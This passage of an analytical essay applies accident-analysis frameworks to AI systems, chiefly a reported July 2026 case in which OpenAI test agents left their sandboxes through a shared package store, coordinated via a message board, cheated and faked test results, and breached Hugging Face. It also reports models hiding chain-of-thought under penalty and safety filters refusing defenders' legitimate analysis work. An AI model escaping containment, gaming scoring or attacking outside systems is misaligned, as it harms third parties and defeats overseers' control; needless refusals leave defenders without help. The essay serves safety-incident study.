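The second recommendation does the most to fix the problem, and it did not require a control structure. Walsh and Schulker's list of events, drawn up before the diagram, already includes the decision to use claims as a stand-in for need. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with their explanation that the engineers had no better measure available.

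The other three recommendations depend more on the diagram, because they follow from missing feedback, poor communication and the algorithm's large share of authority. Walsh and Schulker also warn that giving doctors the final decision helps only if the doctors do not share the algorithm's bias. A simpler analysis would probably have omitted this warning. An investigator who followed Perrow might also have made the fourth recommendation, since putting a doctor between the score and the decision loosens the coupling.

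Their constraint, "System must enroll high-risk patients", is less successful. No algorithm can satisfy it when the programme has too few places, and it misses the complaint in this case, which was about unequal treatment. A constraint that equally sick patients must have equal chances of enrolment would have captured that complaint. Their proposed feedback, the number of chronic conditions among enrolled patients, can show that some group had to be sicker to get in, but it cannot count the people who were left out.

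### A chain of causes for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites Leveson, who spent two decades arguing against explaining accidents as chains of events, but its framework still uses a chain of causes. The framework is modelled on methods like HFACS, a checklist based on Reason's model, and sorts causes into three categories.

- *System factors* are choices made in development, such as the training data, the learning method, the standing instructions to the model, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
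- *Contextual factors* are conditions during use, such as an unclear task, excessive access to tools, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

In Ezell and colleagues' framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. System and contextual factors closely resemble Reason's latent conditions and local triggers, respectively, and a cognitive error is an active failure by a machine. This removes one difficulty with Reason's terms, which reserve active failures for people. The framework has no separate category for supervision or management, although HFACS has a level for each, so it handles the organisational parts of Reason's theory less well than HFACS does.

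Their framework can still cover many of the things a STAMP analyst would look for. In one of their examples, an agent fails to fix a program because it cannot see all the error messages. They call this inadequate visibility into a tool, while Leveson would call it missing feedback. For the retailer's refund agent, they would probably record excessive access to the payment system, which suggests a limit on payouts as directly as a safety constraint does.

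A causal chain is less suited to describing failures caused by a combination of factors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company said that several training changes had each looked beneficial and might have caused the flattery only in combination. Ezell and colleagues use this as an example of a system factor. That classification is accurate, but it doesn't show that the cause may have been an interaction between changes that had passed inspection separately, which is the kind of accident Leveson's account was designed to explain.

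Incident databases depend on voluntary reports and public information, so they usually lack the records that would show why an agent acted as it did. The strongest contribution of Ezell and colleagues is their proposal that developers keep the agent's activity logs, system documentation and information about its tools, and give investigators access to them. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already called on developers to report the "chain of events" and analyse root causes, but did not explain how.

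The records matter even more for control analysis, since a CAST investigator wants to know what each controller believed. Investigators can interview an operator, but a language model has no process model that they can read. The people whom Rismani and colleagues consulted complained of the same lack of insight into what their models had learned. The best available substitute is the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat a test. They also report that when developers penalised a model for such thoughts, it could learn to hide them. Investigators can therefore use the chain of thought as evidence of what a model believed, but they cannot assume that it is complete or accurate.

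### Perrow's word without his claim

In 2018 Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, used Perrow's theory to argue that AI systems were prone to normal accidents. In 2021 Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy combined the theory with research on high reliability organisations in a framework for judging the risks of AI applications. Both works predate the widespread use of AI agents that can spend money or change code.

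Kroll and colleagues use both Perrow and Leveson. They take from Leveson the idea that safety is a property of the whole system, and they regard benchmark scores for fairness, robustness or alignment as properties of a component. Good scores are necessary but not enough to make a system safe, even when nearly all of its functions depend on one large model. Treating such a model as a single part only hides the many inputs and human decisions that went into it.

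Kroll and colleagues take the word "normal" from Perrow. They write that when a system fails, the failure was one of its normal possible behaviours, which the designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it. But they call it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Challenger resulted from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew the risks, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. Perrow agreed about Bhopal and Challenger but not about Three Mile Island, where Kroll and colleagues side with Hopkins against him.

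Their diagnosis is therefore closest to Reason's, although they dismiss the Swiss cheese model because it treats failure as random. That objection applies to the simplified diagram but not to Reason's theory. Their recommendations also match his interests. They want organisations to perceive and communicate risks better, record who is responsible for each requirement, give safety staff senior positions, and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. They share some of Perrow's pessimism, because they think organisations can improve safety but will never finish the work.

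The health algorithm is also one of their examples, but it only partly fits their diagnosis. According to Kroll and colleagues, the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Walsh and Schulker attribute the same choice to limited awareness of the social context. The two accounts may be compatible, but an investigator would have to ask the engineers to find out what they believed.

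### Old categories in the new findings

None of these authors sorts their findings into latent conditions and system accidents, but nearly all the findings can be sorted that way if "system accident" also covers Leveson's sense of the term.

| Finding | Nearest older category | What the control terms add |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff cannot enforce a shutdown (Mylius) | Latent condition | Whose authority is missing, and over whom |
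| A memory reset fails and nobody notices (Mylius) | Component failure | The missing check on the result |
| Small policy changes weaken four activities at once (Carlucci and colleagues) | Latent condition that arose through drift | Who should be reviewing the policies |
| The agent's code becomes the standard for its later code (Carlucci and colleagues) | System accident (Leveson's sense) | The loop through which this happens |
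| A doctor trusts an acceptable alarm too much (Rismani and colleagues) | Active failure, or system accident (Leveson's sense) | The doctor's wrong process model |
| An algorithm predicts cost instead of need (Walsh and Schulker) | Latent condition | The missing feedback on results |

The control terms make each finding more specific, usually by naming a person or a channel. They change the classification only for the agent's code and perhaps for the doctor, where no part has clearly failed and the older accounts would apply only if their terms were broadened. Authors who want a list of repairs do not need the older labels, but the labels still matter to someone who has to decide whether a company could have known better. None of these studies addresses that question for a real developer.

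Perrow's sense of "system accident" does not appear in the table, but this is not evidence against him. Studies that search for hazards beforehand cannot find such an accident, because an analyst who writes down a combination of failures has anticipated it. At most, these studies could show that a later accident was not on their list. Incident databases could help if they recorded how many failures each incident involved and what people expected, but current entries rarely do.

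All the studies also depend on where the analysts drew the boundary of the system. Carlucci and colleagues drew it around the AI company and say that this seems to understate the stakes, because a loss to the company may be a far larger harm to society. Mylius did the same for his demonstration, so each of his six losses is a loss to the company, such as reputation, money or productivity, though he notes that a full analysis might include other losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harmed a different company. That harm would appear on a list like his only as damage to OpenAI.

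## A single case: the July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident under three accounts

The studies of AI systems described so far had either no accident to explain or only a short database entry about one. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is much better documented. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

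### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to break in using only that weakness. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment intended to isolate it from the internet and other agents. But many sandboxes fetched software from the same internal service, the package store.

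On 8 July, agents began using the package store to leave one another messages. They also found a way through it to the internet. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the store this way, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly sold GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find material about the test. They exploited weaknesses in the company's systems and used credentials that its users had accidentally made public. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 units of Hugging Face's data-processing service and downloaded four private code repositories.

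Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face breach. It said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

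OpenAI's report also describes what had happened before the attack:

- **12 May:** An agent in a training run leaves the first message in the package store, asking for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time an internal team notices the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents taking the ExploitGym test gain administrator rights over the store.
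- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the test and to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
- **4–6 July:** The agents' traffic brings the store down. Responders find the compromise, rebuild the store and close the weaknesses they know of.
- **7 July:** The tests resume.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

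The evidence has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they examined, which began on 26 June, and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's account of its own decisions. They read about 1,300 very long agent records, mostly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it misled them. In the analyses below, "inferred" marks a statement that the public record does not settle.

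### As a latent-condition accident

An investigator who follows Reason lists the defences and asks what had weakened each of them before the attack.

| Defence | Earlier decision or condition |
|---|---|
| Filters against cyberattacks | OpenAI switched them off for the test |
| Isolation of the agents | Many sandboxes depended on one package store and, until July, on one shared credential |
| The agents' own restraint | Training had rewarded some agents for getting round the limits of their tasks |
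| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI used it mainly for internal coding, not for research tests |
| Incident response | No protocol covered misbehaving agents (inferred from OpenAI's plan to add one) |
| Hugging Face's barriers | Users had exposed their credentials, and the processing of uploaded datasets had weaknesses |

These conditions fit Reason's definition well because they existed before 11 July and did no harm to Hugging Face until the agents combined them. The package store also shows how a shared condition makes separate defences fail together, because the agents used it both to find one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI drew the same lesson and now wants controls that are independent of one another.

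Switching off the filters was reasonable, because a test with the filters on would have partly measured the filters. But it made the sandbox more important, and the record contains no sign that OpenAI strengthened the sandbox to compensate (inferred).

Reason's worry that investigators might find latent conditions only in hindsight hardly applies here. An auditor in June could have asked why research tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used for coding. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Its staff had seen the message board in May and June, so someone knew of the main weakness before it did serious harm.

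Reason's account has more trouble identifying the active failure. The best human candidate is the 27 June advice not to stop the test, but its effect came two weeks later. The acts with immediate effect were the agents', and Reason reserved the term "active failure" for acts by people.

Some commentators trace the conditions behind the incident beyond OpenAI to governance. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, point out that no US federal rule requires developers to report on models they use only internally. They think the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds of state laws in California, Illinois and New York. They also mention media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such an incident, which would strengthen the case against the company if confirmed.

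The missing rule is a plausible latent condition, but it is hard to show that the rule would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have reported the events of May and June only if the right people had recognised their importance. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board's significance, or even its existence, until later.

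### As a system accident

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) nine days before the two August reports. The essay classifies the incident as a normal accident, drawing on Perrow's idea that complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 to measure the size of the network and that disabled about 6,000 computers because of a bug. The essay does not test either case against Perrow's definition of a system accident.

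The breach involved failures in nearly all of Perrow's kinds of component. The test included tasks that nobody could solve, the store's software had unknown flaws, the procedures did not say when to stop a test (inferred), an operator misjudged an alert, and the environment contained credentials that strangers had left in public.

The failures also interacted in the way Perrow described. The package store connected agents that were supposed to be separate, because they all needed software from it. The oil tank and pump room on the Dauntless Colocotronis were similarly connected by being next to each other. The first message board, in May, didn't require a flaw in the store. Agents wrote their notes with the credentials OpenAI had given them for fetching software, so every part was working as designed, and that stage was a system accident in Leveson's sense. Later, when Hugging Face tried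 to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use a model that it could run on its own computers.

It is less clear whether anyone could have anticipated the interaction. OpenAI blames impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents, which it calls "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but none of the three was rare. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), no model had ever found a solution, and according to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, some were almost certain to meet all three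 conditions.

The attack nevertheless surprised people who knew the field well. One of the outside investigators titled a personal account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI had ample warning that agents were escaping from their sandboxes, but the target and the scale could still be surprising. Perrow's definition does not specify how much of an accident someone must have foreseen before it stops being a system accident.

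Tight coupling is the property that fits worst. A reactor needs cooling even after shutdown, but OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time with no penalty except delay, and it did interrupt its cyber tests in early July. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the attack, which left a lot of slack. Only the last stage was fast, when the agents went from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, on a weekend.

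It is doubtful that the breach meets Perrow's criteria for a system accident. The system was interactively complex, but it was loosely coupled until the last days, and its operators had plenty of warning.

The essay also disagrees with Perrow about what to do. Its author would treat such accidents as lessons that do little harm, and build institutions that respond to them, as Americans did after the Morris worm by founding a computer emergency response team. Perrow could accept that for accidents with small consequences, since he wanted to abandon only technologies that could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI's record is discouraging if the plan is to learn from small accidents. The company had one in late May, another in late June and an outage on 4 July. It learned enough to rebuild the package store, but agents were on the internet again within a day of the restart.

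### As a problem of control

CAST requires the investigator to choose the loss first. Here it is that outsiders gained access to Hugging Face's private data, code and credentials. The hazard is that agents under test can act on systems whose owners have not agreed to take part. Three safety constraints follow from it:

1. Agents under test must not use any system that its owner has not offered for the test.
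2. If an agent does so, OpenAI must detect it and stop the test before the agent can do harm.
3. After an agent has crossed a boundary, the test must not resume until somebody with the authority to refuse has established how it crossed and whether it could do so again.

The table follows the control structure from the legislature down to the agents and ends with Hugging Face, a controller on a separate branch.

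| Controller | What it did | What it believed | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legislators | Required no reports on models in internal use | That the danger begins when a company releases a model (inferred) | Any regular account of incidents inside AI companies |
| OpenAI's board committee and top managers | Oversaw safety in general; their part in the June and July decisions is not public | Unknown | Reports of the events of May and June (inferred) |
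| Leaders of incident response | Had the store rebuilt | That they were dealing with an ordinary security problem, now repaired (inferred) | News of the message board, which some of their staff had |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Advised that the test need not stop | That the activity was part of the test and would stay inside (inferred) | A rule for when to stop; what the internal team had seen in May (inferred) |
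| Researchers who trained the model | Rewarded persistence, and by accident some cheating | That rewards mostly went to proper solutions (inferred) | Systematic review of the model's reasoning during training |
| Researchers who ran the test | Restarted it on 7 July, with approval from someone the record does not name | That the sandbox now held (inferred) | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning during the test |
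| The agents | Attacked Hugging Face | That the scoring would check how they had found their answers, which was false | Correct information about the scoring; a person to ask (inferred) |
| Hugging Face | Ran a dataset that contained an attack, then detected and stopped it | That an unknown party was attacking it | Word from OpenAI about the earlier escapes |

Many entries in the third column are marked "inferred" because OpenAI's report describes what its staff did but rarely why. A CAST investigator would have to interview the person who gave the advice of 27 June. METR's team spoke to nine researchers, but its terms excluded OpenAI's decisions, safeguards and planned repairs.

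The clearest finding is that information did not reach the controllers who needed it. An internal OpenAI team saw the message board in May, and responders identified it again on 27 June, but those who led the response in July did not understand what it meant. The people who could have refused a restart therefore lacked information that others at OpenAI already had. The two companies had a similar problem. For several days after the attack, OpenAI knew what its agents had done to the package store in June and Hugging Face knew what had happened to its own servers, but neither could combine the two.

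Feedback was also much slower than the process. The agents regained access to the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and OpenAI's next useful alert came eleven and a half days later, at noon on 19 July. That alert concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and as far as the record shows, none of OpenAI's controls detected the attack on Hugging Face.

CAST also covers how the control structure changed before the incident. OpenAI's monitoring of research tests seems to have changed little in the spring (inferred), but the agents changed considerably. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly often probed their surroundings beyond what their tasks allowed. Their unauthorised messages to one another became more serious, though not more frequent. OpenAI measured both trends only after the incident. If it had measured them at the time,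 it would have had the repeated measurements that studies of drift towards danger usually lack.

This also explains why the repair of 6 July failed. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Rebuilding the store deleted the old messages but did not change a model that had received rewards for similar behaviour. OpenAI thinks this training made the idea of a message board more likely to occur to the agents. METR did not examine that claim. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller investigation should examine, among other things, the role of particular training runs.

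Many of OpenAI's remedies are the kind that CAST would recommend. Monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI also plans to specify who decides whether to stop a test and who approves restarting it.

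An analyst using CAST might add two remedies to OpenAI's published plan. OpenAI could remove the unsolvable tasks, or give agents a way to report that a task is impossible and reward them for using it. It is unclear from the record whether ExploitGym had such a reporting option. OpenAI could also agree to warn outside companies as soon as agents escape toward their systems. In May, agents in other training runs had used exposed credentials at Hugging Face, but there is no sign that OpenAI told Hugging Face before July (inferred).

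### Is the agent a failed component, a controller, or neither?

The table of controllers includes the agents without giving a reason. An engineer might prefer to call them failed components, and the choice affects which repairs are made.

The agents can be seen as a failed component because they were told to use one particular weakness and nothing else, and they did something else. In a blog post about its findings, OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But training had also taught the agents what to do, and in one training task an agent was rewarded for copying the hidden program it was supposed to recreate. An agent that cheated on ExploitGym departed from its written instructions but continued a pattern that had earned rewards.

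More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, which also looks unlike a breakdown of individual agents. Replacing one of them with another copy would have changed nothing, so the behavior was a feature of the design, which redundancy does not protect against.

The behaviour also does not belong to the model alone. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is OpenAI's own preliminary figure, but such a large effect from a change in surroundings is hard to reconcile with the idea of a defective part. A hundredfold reduction is still not enough to rely on, because it would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent had found the Hugging Face credentials that all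 the others could then use.

The agents fit the definition of a controller better. They met Ashby's four conditions, since they had a goal, could act on other systems, received feedback from them and had some model of their state. That model was wrong in an important respect, because the agents believed that an automatic judge would read their records and reject answers obtained by forbidden means, but OpenAI had not set one up. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this supposed judge worked so they could get round it, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

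A wrong process model explains where the agents directed their effort, but it does not explain why they were willing to attack another company. METR found that the agents often considered their work cheating, although an early report in Fortune (2026) had suggested that they might not have. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part, and a few limited what they did.

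The instructions contained the right constraint and many agents understood it, so "a controller with the wrong constraints" is only half right. These agents gave the constraint less weight than passing the test or helping other agents. In a person this would be a violation, which Amalberti and colleagues distinguish from an error. An analyst using Leveson's approach would ask who was supposed to enforce the constraint, since an instruction that nobody checks and that training sometimes contradicts is weak control.

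There is also a case for "neither". The agents acted together. Some assigned work to others, asked for consent and respected vetoes. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. Together they formed a control structure that nobody at OpenAI had designed. An analyst who drew OpenAI's control structure on 7 July would have drawn many agents with no lines between them.

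One could then treat the group as an opponent, as security engineers treat hackers, instead of as part of the system. Researchers in AI control already plan for models that work against their developers. But in this incident, METR found that the agents mostly wanted to deceive the automatic scoring, with only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. At least 96 of the records contain faked results, though all those that METR found were small trials. The agents fit the description of an opponent better in relation to Hugging Face than to OpenAI.

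An agent is most usefully described as both a controller and a controlled process, because it controls whatever it can reach and OpenAI must control it. A human operator is also both, but can accept responsibility and answer an investigator's questions in a sense that an agent cannot. Responsibility for the agent's choices therefore passes to those who chose its goals, tools and supervision. "Failed component" is the least useful label, because it limits repairs to the model and leaves out the package store, the unsolvable tasks and the decision to restart.

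### The three accounts compared

| | Latent-condition accident | System accident (Perrow's sense) | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes found | Weak or missing defences, and the decisions behind them | Unplanned connections through the package store; the combination of unsolvable tasks, persistence and messages | Missing information at each level; no clear authority over the restart; a model that changed while its monitoring did not |
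| Causes missed or hard to express | The agents' own beliefs and their cooperation | Ignored warnings, and the people who could have acted on them | Whether commercial pressure hurried the restart; whether such tests are too dangerous to run at all |
| Remedies | Independent defences, wider monitoring, a response protocol | Fewer shared services, fewer agents at once, or no such tests | Rules for stopping and restarting, faster feedback, warnings to outsiders |
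| Recurrence | Less likely as the conditions are repaired | To be expected in another form unless somebody loosens or simplifies the system | Possible whenever a constraint lacks enforcement; no estimate of how often |

The three accounts' remedies overlap more than their explanations do. OpenAI could adopt nearly all of the remedies, and its plan already includes much of the first and third columns. The plan also goes partway towards Perrow's remedies, because the company has removed the package store from the agents' environment. The accounts differ mainly on whether to keep running the tests. Only Perrow's makes stopping them a standard option, and this case only partly supports stopping, because OpenAI had not yet tried running the tests under good supervision.

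The entry on commercial pressure in the CAST column reflects the evidence as much as the method. An analyst could treat competition as an influence on managers, but the public record contains nothing about why OpenAI resumed testing three days after the outage. An investigator following Reason would also ask about it and find no answer.

The comparison also favours CAST because the CAST analysis came last and could use facts that the other two had already brought out. Underwood's second analysis of the Grayrigg derailment had the same advantage. All three analyses also depend on reports whose writers knew the outcome and selected their facts accordingly. A single case analysed with hindsight by one author can show how each method handles a particular set of facts, but it cannot validate a method.

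### Where the disagreement went

CAST let the analyst list causes and repairs without first deciding whether the breach was a latent-condition accident or a system accident. But those labels reflect a disagreement about whether OpenAI could have known, and the analyst faced it again when choosing the boundary and the constraints.

The time boundary of the analysis matters most. METR's review period began on 26 June, and nearly all the records its team read date from 7 July or later. Within that period, the incident looks like one in which agents suddenly discovered one another and achieved things no single agent could have done, which resembles Perrow's account. An analyst who starts in May and includes the responders finds repeated warnings and an inadequate repair, which resembles Reason's. One who includes the legislature finds a gap in the law. CAST calls for examining higher levels of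 control and past changes, which discourages the narrowest boundary, but it has no rule for how far back to start.

The wording of the constraint has a similar effect:

- *Agents under test must not reach the internet without permission.* Agents broke this by 26 May, so in July OpenAI was failing to deal with a breach that some of its staff had already noticed.
- *Agents must not use other people's accounts without permission.* An agent broke this on 13 May, when it used an exposed credential at Hugging Face.
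- *Agents must not break into another company's systems.* As far as the record shows, agents first broke this in July, and the earlier events were only warnings.

An analyst working for Hugging Face and one working for OpenAI could each follow the steps of CAST correctly, choose different constraints from this list, and report different accidents.

Still, the disagreement narrowed when it moved. Whether an interaction was "unforeseeable" is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI's report partly establishes the facts about who knew of the message board on 27 June. Those facts support the conclusion that people at OpenAI could have foreseen further escapes, although nothing published shows that anyone foresaw an attack on this scale. Someone deciding whether the company was negligent would learn more from that than from either label, but would still have to decide whether the accident began in May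 or in July, a question CAST does not settle.
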